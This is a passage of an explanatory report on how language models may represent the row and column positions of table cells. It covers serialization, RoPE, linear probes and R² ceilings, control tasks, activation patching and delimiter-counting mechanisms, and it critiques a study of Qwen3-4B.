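# Row and Column Coordinates in the Residual Streams of Language Models

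## How a table becomes a sequence, and what counts as a coordinate

A language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens can be words, parts of words, numbers, or punctuation marks. The model's input is always a single sequence of tokens, so anyone who puts a two-dimensional table into a prompt must first write it out as a sequence, a step called serialization. Language models can still answer many questions that depend on rows and columns, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, have begun to ask how. A coordinate is a number that gives an item's position in a structure. One hypothesis is that a model's internal activations contain one coordinate for a cell's row and another for its column, and that each varies along an approximately straight direction in the space of activations.

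Tables are usually serialized in row-major order, with the header line first, then each row in turn, and delimiters marking where cells and rows end. Markdown separates cells with pipes and rows with newlines. Comma-separated files use commas and newlines, and HTML wraps each cell and row in tags. Column-major text gives each column in full before starting the next.

Whether a table is written in row-major or column-major order has large effects on how well models read it. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) wrote the same 256-cell tables both ways, with each header beside its own values in the column-major version, and asked three small models to look up one cell. With 64 rows and 4 columns, accuracy was 42.3 to 54.0 percentage points higher for row-major text. With 4 rows and 64 columns, it was 35.0 to 59.0 points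 higher for column-major text. On the wide tables in row-major form, one Qwen model with 3 billion parameters returned a value from the correct row in 69.0% of prompts but from the correct column in only 4.0%, where choosing a cell at random would give 25% and 1.6%. Row-major text names each column only once, at the top, so a model has to link each header's position in the line to the same position in every later row. A column coordinate could provide that link. The errors are consistent with a fragile coordinate, but also with other explanations, and Ma and colleagues identify no mechanism.

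### A small table, token by token

The following table has three columns and cells of unequal length. It is formatted with pipes and newlines, the format that *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses to study cell location.

```
name | home | age
Ana | New York City | 41
Bo | Lima | 63
```

Suppose that each word, number, pipe and newline is one token. (Real tokenizers cut less neatly.) The model then receives twenty tokens in this order, with ↵ for the newline:

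```
name   |    home   |     age    ↵
1      2    3      4     5      6

Ana    |    New    York  City   |     41    ↵
7      8    9      10    11     12    13    14

Bo     |    Lima   |     63     ↵
15     16   17     18    19     20
```

After the table comes a question, "What is the age of Bo? Answer:", which fills tokens 21 to 29.

If we number the columns from 1 and call the header line row 0, the third column consists of tokens 5, 13 and 19. The first two are eight tokens apart and the last two are six apart, so no fixed number of tokens corresponds to moving down one row. Position within the line doesn't identify the column either. The third-column entry is the fifth token of the header line, the seventh of Ana's line and the fifth of Bo's, while the fifth token of Ana's line is "City", which belongs to column 2. In each line, however, two pipes precede the third-column entry.

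### What the transformer does with the sequence

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector held at a token position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream of that position. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the update for token i at layer l is

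h_i^l = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^l + f_i^l,

where a is the output of the attention heads and f the output of a small feed-forward network, the MLP. The MLP works on one position at a time. Only the attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at position i and a key vector at each position j, takes their dot product as a score, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the correspondingly weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream at i.

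A causal mask restricts this traffic: a token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, never on later ones. If ℓ_ij is the score between positions i and j, the weight is

α_ij = exp(ℓ_ij) / Σ_{k ≤ i} exp(ℓ_ik) for j ≤ i, and zero otherwise.

In the example, the vector at "41" (token 13) can carry information from the header "age" but not from Bo's row or the question, which come later. The vectors at the table's tokens are therefore the same for every question when the question follows the table, whereas they can reflect which cell the question is about when it comes first. Papers on table experiments need to state which order they used.

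Attention by itself ignores order, so most models add rotary position embedding (RoPE). As Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, set it out, RoPE splits each query and each key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the standard setting the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. The two rotations partly cancel in the dot product, which leaves

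score(i, j) = q_iᵀ R^(j−i) k_j,

so that position enters the score only through the offset j − i. Barbero and colleagues also prove that for any query and any distance there is a key that makes attention peak at exactly that distance, and they found heads in Gemma 7B that attend to the previous token in this way. A head of that kind can pick out the token six places back. In the example this leads from "63" to "41", the entry above it, but from "41" it leads to "Ana" in the first column, because the header "age" is eight places back.

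RoPE acts only on queries and keys, so the six pipes in the example have the same residual stream vector at the input. If the vectors for the pipes at tokens 16 and 18 later differ in a way that reveals the column, the layers up to that point must have computed the difference.

Absolute token position also gets into the network. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained causal models with no position signal and could still recover absolute position from their activations. They conjecture that the mask lets a model estimate how many tokens precede the current one. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces the effect in RoPE models to two sources: the sum in the denominator of the fraction above, which has more terms for later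 tokens, and position-dependent content in the residual stream, which flows into the queries and keys. The effect on attention is strongest over the first five tokens and small after about 25. The residual stream of a later token, such as token 200, may still hold a trace of its position, so a search for row numbers has to account for that.

At the last token, the model compares the residual stream with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability.

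A direction is a vector of length one. If a residual stream has only three entries, h = (3, 1, 2), its projection onto the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is the dot product 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, which measures how far h extends along u. A linear subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions among them. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions that span the subspace, UUᵀh is the part of h that lies in the subspace. A table's column index lies along u if u·h changes by about the same amount with each table column to the right.

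### What a column index is easily confused with

In ordinary tables, several other quantities correlate with the column index, so a method that finds one of them may appear to have found the index. Small edits to the example separate these quantities from the index. The table below tracks the cell "63" across these edits. Distance is the number of tokens from that cell to the end of the prompt.

| Edit | Token position | Distance | Column index | Header | Answer to "age of Bo" |
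|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 10 | 3 | age | 63 |
| "Lima" becomes "Rio de Janeiro" | 21 | 10 | 3 | age | 63 |
| Four more words in the question | 19 | 14 | 3 | age | 63 |
| Columns 2 and 3 change places, headers included | 17 | 12 | 2 | age | 63 |
| Only the words "home" and "age" change places | 19 | 10 | 3 | home | Lima |

Lengthening a cell shifts the token positions after it but doesn't change the index. Lengthening the question changes only the distance. The last two edits separate the index from header identity, which is the attribute a cell belongs to. Swapping whole columns changes a cell's index but not its header, while swapping only the header words changes its header but not its index.

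Distinguishing a column index from a code for individual cells requires a different test. A model could give every cell an arbitrary tag and find "63" by its tag. Such tags could support every lookup in this table without indicating that "41" and "63" share a column, whereas a column index has the same value for both. The test is to fit a column decoder on some rows and evaluate it on held-out rows, where arbitrary tags carry no information about which column a cell is in.

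Row indices are harder to separate from token position than column indices are. In row-major text, the row number never falls as token position rises. For example, tokens 7 to 14 are row 1 and tokens 15 to 20 are row 2. Token position therefore determines the row within one table, and still predicts it well across tables of similar width. The column index returns to 1 at each newline, so position alone predicts it badly.

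Looking up a cell by its headers does not require row or column numbers. TAPAS, an earlier model built for tables, receives these numbers as part of its input. In *TABLEFORMER*, Yang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) shuffled rows and columns together with their headers, which leaves the correct answers unchanged. The accuracy of the larger basic version of TAPAS on a set of sequential table questions fell from 66.8% to 60.5%. Their own model learns from relations such as "same row" and "cell to its column header" instead of row and column numbers, and its accuracy stayed at 70.3% after the shuffle. On a second task, judging whether a statement agrees with a table, TAPAS lost only about one point, so how much depending on order reduces accuracy varies with the task. An ordinary language model receives neither the numbers nor the relations and has to construct whatever it uses from the text.

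### Intervening on activations

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run and measures how the output changes. Suppose the clean prompt asks for Bo's age and the corrupted prompt asks for Bo's home. A researcher runs the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs the corrupted prompt while overwriting the residual stream at one layer and one token with the saved vector. If the answer moves from "Lima" towards "63", that vector carried relevant information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising, and they call patching corrupted activations into the clean run noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, and the results can differ. If the model needs two components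 together, restoring only one does not recover the answer, but damaging only one breaks it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer and damaging only one does not break it.

A patch can only reveal what differs between the two prompts. Here, changing "age" to "home" changes both the header identity and the column index, so a successful patch doesn't show which one mattered. A better pair keeps the question the same and swaps columns 2 and 3 in the table. The researcher then takes the vector at the word "age" in the question from the original run and puts it into the run with the rearranged table. If the model relies on a column index stored in that vector, it should go to column 3 and answer "Lima". If it relies on the header, it should still answer "63".

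The effect score puts such results on a common scale. Let LD be the logit difference, the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus that of the corrupted prompt's answer. Then

effect = (LD_patch − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt).

Suppose the logit for "63" is 4 higher than the logit for "Lima" in the clean run, 2 lower in the corrupted run, and 2.5 higher after the patch. The effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean difference. Scores can fall outside this range, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes of a closely related measure. In this example, a patched difference of 5.2 would give a score of 1.2. The score uses only two logits, so a high value does not guarantee that the model now outputs the clean answer rather than some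 third token.

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the residual stream, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. To steer by column, a researcher might average the differences between activations at neighbouring headers to get a vector for one step to the right. The researcher could then add twice that vector where the model represents "name" and check whether the model now returns the age, two columns to the right. A large α can push activations outside the range that ordinary text produces, so successful steering shows that the model responds to the vector, but not that it normally relies on it.

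Projection ablation removes the part of an activation that lies in a given subspace: h′ = h − UUᵀh. In the earlier example, removing the direction u leaves (3, 1, 2) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose projection onto u is zero. Ruscio and colleagues tried this on the direction that best predicts token position, as one of several targeted ablations, and report that the absolute-position structure in attention resists this kind of localization. Setting the projection to zero is also an arbitrary choice. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point about ablation in general and consider the average over a dataset a slightly more principled replacement. Interchange interventions instead swap in the same part of the activation from another input, and distributed alignment search trains the subspace used for the swap.

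### Four claims of increasing strength

The hypothesis of row and column coordinates contains four separate claims:

1. The coordinate is decodable: a simple function of the activations predicts the row or column index, including in tables that played no part in fitting it.
2. Its geometry is linear: equal steps in the index correspond to equal steps along one direction.
3. Row and column are separable: it is possible to change one and leave the other as it was.
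4. The model uses the coordinate: when the index in the activations changes, the answer changes as that index would dictate.

Columns can be decodable, even by a linear decoder, without being arranged linearly in activation space. Suppose the average activations for columns 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The first entry is the column number, but the points lie on a parabola. The step from column 1 to column 2 is (1, 3), and adding it to column 2's average gives (3, 7) instead of (3, 9).

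Two coordinates can each be linear and still interfere. Suppose moving down one row adds (1, 0) to the activation and moving right one column adds (0.8, 0.6). A decoder that uses both entries can recover both indices without error. But each move to the right also raises the projection onto the row direction by 0.8, so any later component that reads the row from that projection alone will overestimate it by 0.8 rows per column.

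A model may not use its row and column coordinates to answer a question, even when they are cleanly separated. The coordinates could be a by-product of another computation, such as predicting when the next newline is due, while the model finds Bo's age by matching the word "age" to its header. A model could also rely heavily on a column index that it stores along a curve, so evidence that the index does not lie along a straight line would not be evidence that the model doesn't use it.

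## Reading row and column numbers with linear probes

Of the four claims, decodability is the easiest to test. The usual instrument is a linear probe, a linear function that a researcher fits to predict a label from activations while the model stays frozen. For a token with residual stream h_i at some layer, the probe's prediction is

ẑ_i = w·h_i + b,

where w has one weight for each entry of h_i and b is a constant. Ridge regression chooses the w and b that minimize

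Σ_i (z_i − ẑ_i)² + λ‖w‖²,

where z_i is the true label. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets how much it counts. A residual stream typically has thousands of entries with overlapping information, so many sets of weights fit the same data about equally well, and the penalty favours small ones.

The score of a probe is the coefficient of determination,

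R² = 1 − Σ_i (z_i − ẑ_i)² / Σ_i (z_i − z̄)²,

where z̄ is the mean label. Suppose three cells have the labels 0, 0.5 and 1, and the probe predicts 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The squared errors add up to 0.05 and the squared distances from the mean to 0.5, so R² is 0.9. Always predicting the mean gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative score, which happens easily on data that played no part in the fit.

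### Five hundred synthetic tables

Zhang and colleagues generated 500 tables, each with 4 to 20 rows and 4 to 20 columns, with both numbers chosen at random. The first column holds row headers such as names, roles or ids. The other column headers come from a pool of 83 categories, such as fabrics and gemstones, that share no values. The cell values are random, so a model can't answer from memory. Each prompt contains one worked example, the table, and a question that names a row header and a column header.

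The researchers tested five models and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the cell exactly. Qwen3-0.6B got 38.8% right, Llama-3.2-3B 52.8%, Llama-3.1-8B 70.0%, Qwen3-4B 90.0% and Qwen2.5-32B 98.0%. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. Most of the researchers' analysis concerns Qwen3-4B.

At each layer of that model, they fitted separate ridge probes for rows and columns, with λ = 1, on 80% of the tokens and scored them on the remaining 20%. For tokens inside cells, both scores level off between layers 17 and 23 and peak at layer 17, with an R² of 0.954 for columns and 0.809 for rows. Probes on delimiter tokens score above 0.95 much earlier in the network, which is relevant to how the coordinates arise. Column probes also exceed 0.90 in the middle layers when the same kind of table is in comma-separated or HTML form. However, Zhang and colleagues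 fitted those probes on each format separately, so the result doesn't show whether one direction works for all three.

They also plotted the predictions at layer 17 token by token. The predicted column number rises steadily through each row and drops back to zero at the start of the next. The predicted row number stays roughly constant within each row and steps up at the start of the next.

Zhang and colleagues infer from the sawtooth that the model runs a counter that resets at each row boundary. The plot alone can't support that, because the true column index is itself a sawtooth, so any accurate probe would produce one however the model computed the values. The staircase does rule out a row probe that tracks only token position, because token position rises with every token and would produce a ramp. The level steps suggest that the activations distinguish rows as such.

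### The most a row probe can score

Because the tables differ in size, Zhang and colleagues train the probes to predict each index divided by its largest value in the table. With rows numbered from 0, a cell in row r of a table with R rows has the label r/(R − 1), so the label is always 0 in the first row and 1 in the last. The fourth row (r = 3) has the label 1 in a 4-row table and 0.16 in a 20-row table.

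A label that depends on the table's size is harder to predict for rows than for columns. By the end of the header line, the model has processed every column header, so the activations at all later cells can encode the number of columns. But at a token in the fourth row, the model can't use anything that comes later, and nothing earlier indicates whether the table ends there or continues for sixteen more rows. No probe can therefore predict the row label exactly, even if the activations contain a perfect row index.

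It is possible to work out how high the score can go. Zhang and colleagues do not do so, and the figures that follow are this report's own calculation. With heights uniform from 4 to 20, there are 204 combinations of a table height and a row within it. If every table token counts equally, these combinations are equally common. The best prediction from the row index alone is the average label over all heights that contain such a row:

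g(r) = average of r/(R − 1) over R from max(4, r + 1) to 20.

For the fourth row, this is 0.36. The ceiling on R² is the share of the labels' variance that g captures, which is 0.0734 / 0.0989, or about 0.74. The next table gives the ceiling under other assumptions.

| Information available to the prediction | Highest possible R² for rows |
|---|---|
| Row index, in a straight-line formula | 0.69 |
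| Row index, in any formula | 0.74 |
| The same, if the header line counts as a row | 0.76 |
| Row index, and whether the row in the question has already appeared | 0.78 |
| The same, if the header line counts as a row | 0.80 |
| Row index and number of rows, each with its own weight | 0.88 |
| Row index and number of rows, in any formula | 1.00 |

The entries on the row in the question are included because the order of the prompt is unclear. Zhang and colleagues define the prompt with the question after the table, but their printed sample puts the question first. If the question comes first, a model that has not yet reached the row in the question can predict that more rows will follow. The ceiling also falls from 0.74 to 0.67 if every table counts equally instead of every token.

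The reported 0.809 is therefore too high for a probe that can use only the row index. Under the most generous reading of the prompt, such a probe could score at most 0.80, and a linear probe could reach that only if the activations already contained the best possible guess.

The excess more likely comes from how the data were split into training and test sets. Zhang and colleagues describe randomly splitting token–coordinate pairs, not whole tables. Even the smallest table has 16 cells, so practically every table in the test set would also have tokens in the training set. Tokens in the same table share its headers and earlier rows as context, so their activations probably share features that identify the table. The probe's weights on those features can lower its predictions for a table that turned out to be long and raise them for a short one. This has the same effect as adding the row count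 as a separate term, which could allow a linear probe to reach 0.88. Refitting the probes with whole tables held out would show whether this happened.

The labels alone would produce a gap about as large as the one between 0.954 and 0.809, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the model navigates mainly by column and treats row positions as secondary. The ceiling for columns is 1, or about 0.98 if the sample includes the header line, where the column count is still unknown. The row probe is therefore at or above its ceiling, while the column probe is slightly below its own. Rows may still be secondary in Qwen3-4B, but these two scores are not evidence of that. A fairer comparison would use the plain index as the label for both, or state the row count before the table begins.

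By the same arithmetic, a column index alone could give a score of at most 0.74, and an index and a column count with separate weights could give at most 0.88. To reach 0.954, the activations must contain something close to the ratio itself, or the index and the count in some nonlinear form from which a linear function can approximate the ratio. Zhang and colleagues therefore decoded how far across the table a cell lies. A value of 0.5 is the third column in a five-column table but the sixth in an eleven-column table, so their score does not establish that the model holds a column number with the same value in tables of every width.

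They also report that the predictions stray more from the truth as tables grow, and conclude that the model's capacity to understand tables declines with size. *TableMaster* (2025) did find that accuracy tends to fall as tables grow, whether size is measured by rows, columns, area or tokens. But the label itself inflates the error in larger tables. A miss of 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1 is 0.15 of a column in a 4-column table and 0.95 of a column in a 20-column table. For rows, the best guess of 0.36 for the fourth row is about two rows too low in a 4-row table and about four rows too high in a 20-row table. The plotted error would therefore grow even if the model tracked large tables as well as small ones.

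### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A probe can also score highly on something the model never computed. Activations retain a great deal about the input, and a flexible enough probe can compute the answer from that information itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, paired a real task with a control task. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 tags, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have no pattern, so the probe can only succeed by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

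Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on the control shows that it could have memorized nearly everything in the real task. This is one reason to prefer linear probes for coordinates, though scoring 71.2% on random tags still takes a lot of memorization.

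Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and slightly more accurate on its first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A similar effect could go unnoticed in a curve of R² by layer, like the one that peaks at layer 17.

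In the table experiment, the corresponding control would give each cell value a random "column" that it keeps in all tables. In the real task, a probe can also identify the first column by memorizing words, because only that column contains names, roles or ids. By the same calculation as before, knowing only whether a cell is in the first column gives an R² of 0.23.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the logic of control tasks. The study turned part-of-speech tagging into a prompting task for the model, and this method reached 74.48% on random tags, even though other tests suggested that it was the more selective kind of probe. If the activations identify each word, they already contain the information needed to predict random labels, and a high control score then reflects the activations as much as the probe.

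A bigger problem for table coordinates is that a row probe could be highly selective while relying entirely on token position, because it would do well on real rows and badly on random word labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, but this probe's selectivity would not show that they encode row number.

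The remedy is to design the control around the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Success depends partly on how early in the reasoning the state occurs, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can predict only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and success. Probes trained on the real labels beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases. Their area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was higher by an average of 0.284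 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

The same shuffle would work for tables. A researcher would randomly shuffle the row labels among tokens at the same position, such as all tokens at position 150 across the 500 tables, and then refit the probe. The refitted probe's score is due to token position, so only the amount by which the original probe's score exceeds it is evidence of a row coordinate.

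Shuffling all labels without regard to position is a cruder test, but it carries over easily to numerical labels. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) averages ten such shuffles and reports

1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the shuffled task).

With squared error, this score equals R² if the shuffled probe learns nothing and predicts the mean. If the shuffled probe overfits, its test error is larger than the error from predicting the mean, and the score overstates how well the real probe performs. For example, when the shuffled probe has an R² of −1, a real probe that always predicts the mean scores 0.5.

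### Untrained networks

Part of what a probe finds may come from the architecture. Researchers can test this by fitting the same probe to a network with random weights. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) fed random vectors to an untrained causal transformer with no position signal, so neither training nor the meaning of the text could affect the result. Their probe, a small neural network, still predicted each token's position in a 512-token sequence more accurately than always guessing the middle, which is off by 128 positions on average. The accuracy rose with the number of layers.

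With random weights, a head spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens available to it, so its output at position m is close to an average of m random vectors. The variance of such an average is proportional to 1/m. Entries at position 100 have about a tenth of the variance of entries at position 10, but between positions 400 and 410 the variance falls by only about 2%, which makes late positions hard to tell apart. Chi and colleagues found a similar decline in the lower layers of a trained model.

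Token position predicts the row in row-major text, so a row probe on a random network might reach a respectable R². The value is hard to guess because a linear probe can't read a variance directly. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) compared several inputs for position probes and found that the raw vectors gave the worst test results in untrained models. Similarity between tokens worked best in almost all layers, before and after training. Those models also lacked RoPE, which Qwen and Llama have. The baseline therefore has to come from an untrained copy of the model under study, with the same tables and the same ridge probe.

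*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes this type of comparison for a language task. The trained and random models have the same trainable parts and differ only in the frozen transformer's weights, so any difference in score comes from what the transformer learned. No control task or untrained baseline is on record for Zhang and colleagues' results of 0.954 and 0.809.

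### A perfect fit in a grid world

A good fit can mean little when data are scarce, as a study of spatial navigation shows. In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) had Llama models guide an agent to a goal on a 5 by 5 grid. He described the grid in six text formats, including explicit coordinates in JSON, a picture made of symbols, and prose about each row. For each format and each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, he averaged the activations over all input tokens and fitted a linear regression to predict which cells held the agent and the goal.

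All 192 regressions had an R² of exactly 1.0 on their training data. This was almost inevitable, because a regression with more weights than examples and no penalty can generally fit any labels, including random ones. Each layer of the model has 4,096 entries, while each format supplied at most 500 examples (50 trials of 3 to 10 steps), 90% of which were used for training.

The regressions scored better on the remaining 10% than regressions fitted to shuffled labels, at every layer and in every format. Martorell concludes that information about the grid is present throughout the network. However, the shuffled regressions had strongly negative scores, so a constant guess at the mean would also have beaten them. The comparison shows that the activations carry some information about the grid, and the R² on test data indicates how much.

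The regressions transferred poorly between formats. When Martorell fitted a regression on one format and tested it on another, R² dropped so far that he cut off his chart's colour scale at −15. The drop was smaller between similar formats, such as JSON and chess notation. In the last layer, R² was generally higher than the average over all layers, but only regressions tested on the format they were fitted on did significantly better than shuffled labels. Most of what the regressions found was therefore specific to the wording of the prompt.

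He then searched for single entries of the activations that correlated with the agent's position in all six formats. No entry tracked a particular cell in every format, but 448 tracked the horizontal coordinate and 258 the vertical one, more than in a comparison with shuffled entries. This is better evidence for a format-independent coordinate than any of the regressions. (Silencing the position-related entries did not reduce the model's success at reaching the goal, an early hint that decodable information need not be in use.)

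Zhang and colleagues have far more data, with 500 tables averaging 144 cells each, or about 72,000 cells, so their probes cannot simply match every label. But cells from the same table are not independent examples. For any property that varies only between tables, such as the number of rows, the sample size is 500, and a probe with thousands of weights can overfit to it just as Martorell's regressions did.

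### Splits that a sound probe needs

Each table should go entirely into either the training set or the test set. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) follows this rule for a related coordinate, the ordering index, which is an item's place in the order a text introduces such items. Its prompts list 20 objects in 20 boxes, and the probe predicts a box's place in the list from the activation at the box's letter. The paper fits the probe on 1,000 prompts and tests it on 1,000 others, drawing both sets afresh eight times. The objects change places from prompt to prompt, so an object's name doesn't reveal its position. Any rescaling or compression of the activations should also be fitted on the training data alone, as in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026); otherwise the test set influences the probe before testing.

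Holding out table sizes tests whether the probe has found an index or a proportion. A researcher could fit it on tables with 4 to 12 columns and test it on tables with 13 to 20. The plain index is the better label for this test, because if the probe correctly places a fifteenth column without having been trained on one, the index evidently continues along the same direction. A good score with Zhang and colleagues' label would be weaker evidence about the index, since that label's values still lie between 0 and 1 in the wider tables.

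Testing the probe on headers it wasn't fitted on helps rule out memorized vocabulary. The 83 categories share no values, so it would be simple to fit the probe on 60 of them and test it on tables made from the other 23. In some of the tables, the names and roles should also appear outside the first column, so that these words no longer mark the start of a row.

Splitting the training and test tables by cell length shows whether a probe has learned the column index or a token count. In Zhang and colleagues' sample prompt, every cell is a single word, so the number of tokens since the last newline indicates the column almost as well as the index itself. A probe that has learned the token count from such tables will fail on tables with cells of one to five words, because it will place any cell that follows a long one too far to the right.

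## How models compute the coordinates by counting delimiters

In every line of the running example, the third-column entry follows the second pipe, and Zhang and colleagues propose that Qwen3-4B finds its columns by counting such delimiters. In their account, each pipe advances a column count, each newline resets that count and advances a row count, and the words in a cell then take over the numbers worked out at the delimiters. For Bo's line, with the header line as row 0, the counts would be:

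```
position   14    15    16    17    18    19
token      ↵     Bo    |     Lima  |     63
column     1     1     2     2     3     3
row        2     2     2     2     2     2
```

The newline at token 14 sets the column to 1 and raises the row from 1 to 2. The pipe at token 16 raises the column to 2, which is the value "Lima" gets. In Ana's line, "New", "York" and "City" would all get column 2 from the pipe at token 8, so the length of the cell wouldn't affect the column.

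Each layer of a transformer updates all positions at once, so the model can't count delimiters with the linear scan that Zhang and colleagues describe. If each pipe added one to the finished count of the pipe before it, the count would advance by one pipe per layer and take 19 layers to reach the end of a 20-column row. Probes already find accurate coordinates at the delimiters in the early layers, so each pipe would have to attend to the earlier delimiters directly and get its number in a few steps.

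### Counting with averages

Counting delimiters is hard for attention because it computes averages, not sums. If a head at a pipe attends equally to every pipe so far in the line, the average is the same for two pipes as for ten, because all pipes enter the network with the same vector. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves more generally that attention without position signals or a causal mask preserves the ratio of the tokens in a sequence but not their number. For example, the strings 10 and 1100 get the same representation.

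A reference token solves the problem. Suppose the head gives equal weight to the latest newline and to every pipe since then, including the current one. After n pipes, the newline's weight is 1/(n + 1), which is 1/2 at token 16 and 1/3 at token 18. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) describes a closely related construction, in which attention yields the inverse of a count and an MLP then recovers the count. Because the reference is the latest newline, the count restarts on every line. A head could count rows in the same way, with newlines in place of pipes and the first token of the prompt as the reference. The difficult part of counting pipes is ignoring those on earlier lines, which requires relative position or a row count from an earlier layer.

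Trained networks contain attention heads that count. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) found counting rules in GPT-2 small as early as the first layer. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) identifies three heads in layer 18 of a language model whose combined output grows smoothly as a sentence approaches a target length. *Contextual Counting* (2024) is closest to the table case. It trained a small transformer to count the 1s in one region of a sequence divided by delimiters. In the transformer's first layer, the 1s attend only to the delimiters before them, which is enough to determine which region each 1 is in.

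In that network, however, each ordinary token computes its own region. A language model could do the same with tables, with each cell attending to all the delimiters before it and no delimiter holding a finished count. Both methods count delimiters, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that the pipes compute the coordinate first and then pass it on needs separate evidence.

Counting by inverse weights also becomes less precise as the count rises. Adding a second pipe changes the newline's weight by 0.17, while adding a 19th changes it by less than 0.003. Models do have more trouble with wide tables. In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, which varied the numbers of rows and columns independently, each doubling of the columns in row-major text multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.41, while each doubling of the rows multiplied them by 0.80. But extra columns also move every cell further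 from its header, so several mechanisms could explain this decline.

### Delimiters before cells

Zhang and colleagues infer that the model computes coordinates at the delimiters and then passes them to the cells. Their first evidence is that probes on delimiter tokens have an R² above 0.95 in the early layers, whereas probes on cell tokens reach a stable high score only after layer 15. In deep layers, the two kinds of probe have comparable scores.

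The same lag appears in comma-separated text, where the delimiter is the comma, and in HTML, where it is the tag that closes a cell. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) traced how 16 models process tables and likewise found that, for most of the models, differences between Markdown and HTML were within the margin of uncertainty.

The HTML result undermines the inference from timing, though. A closing tag comes after its cell, so the causal mask prevents it from passing anything to that cell. Yet the probe on the closing tag becomes accurate several layers before the probe on the cell. The lag therefore appears even where the transfer can't happen, so it needs another explanation.

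Delimiters may simply be easier to probe. Every pipe is the same token, so any difference between two pipes' activations comes from their context. Cells contain different words, and a probe has to separate the column from the variation between those words. A cell could therefore receive its coordinate as early as a pipe does and still score worse. Zhang and colleagues could check this by filling a table with a single repeated word, which would make the cells as uniform as the pipes. If the cells still lagged behind the pipes, that would show that they receive their coordinates later.

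A score above 0.95 is also weaker evidence of counting than it appears, because the probes predict a proportion of the table's width, which a head can approximate by averaging over pipes. For example, a head could attend equally to each pipe in the header line and each pipe so far in the current line. If the label at a pipe is z, the current line then receives z/(1 + z) of the attention, whatever the table's width. In Bo's line, this share is 1/3 at the first pipe and 1/2 at the second. If the labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear function of this share predicts them with an R² of about 0.97. Such a head would compare two groups of pipes without representing "column 3", but it is unknown whether Qwen3-4B has one.

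*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) provides independent support for the idea that delimiters carry coordinates. It breaks a model's activations down into features, each of which responds to a particular kind of input, and examines which features respond to the separator tokens in 20 synthetic Markdown tables. Some are specific to particular rows and others to particular columns. These features were not selected by fitting a regression to coordinates, but they don't show how the model computes the coordinates.

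### Patching the heads that track delimiters

To test for a causal role, Zhang and colleagues ranked attention heads by how well probes predict the row or column index, once at cell tokens and once at delimiters, and took the top 20 from each ranking. They then swapped rows or columns in the table without changing the question. Into the run with the swapped table, they copied the chosen heads' activations at the target cell from the original run.

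The heads Zhang and colleagues chose at delimiters had effect scores of 0.958 for columns and 0.527 for rows, compared with 0.025 and 0.006 for the heads they chose at cells. They conclude that the delimiter is the causal origin of the coordinate system and that the cells only receive the result.

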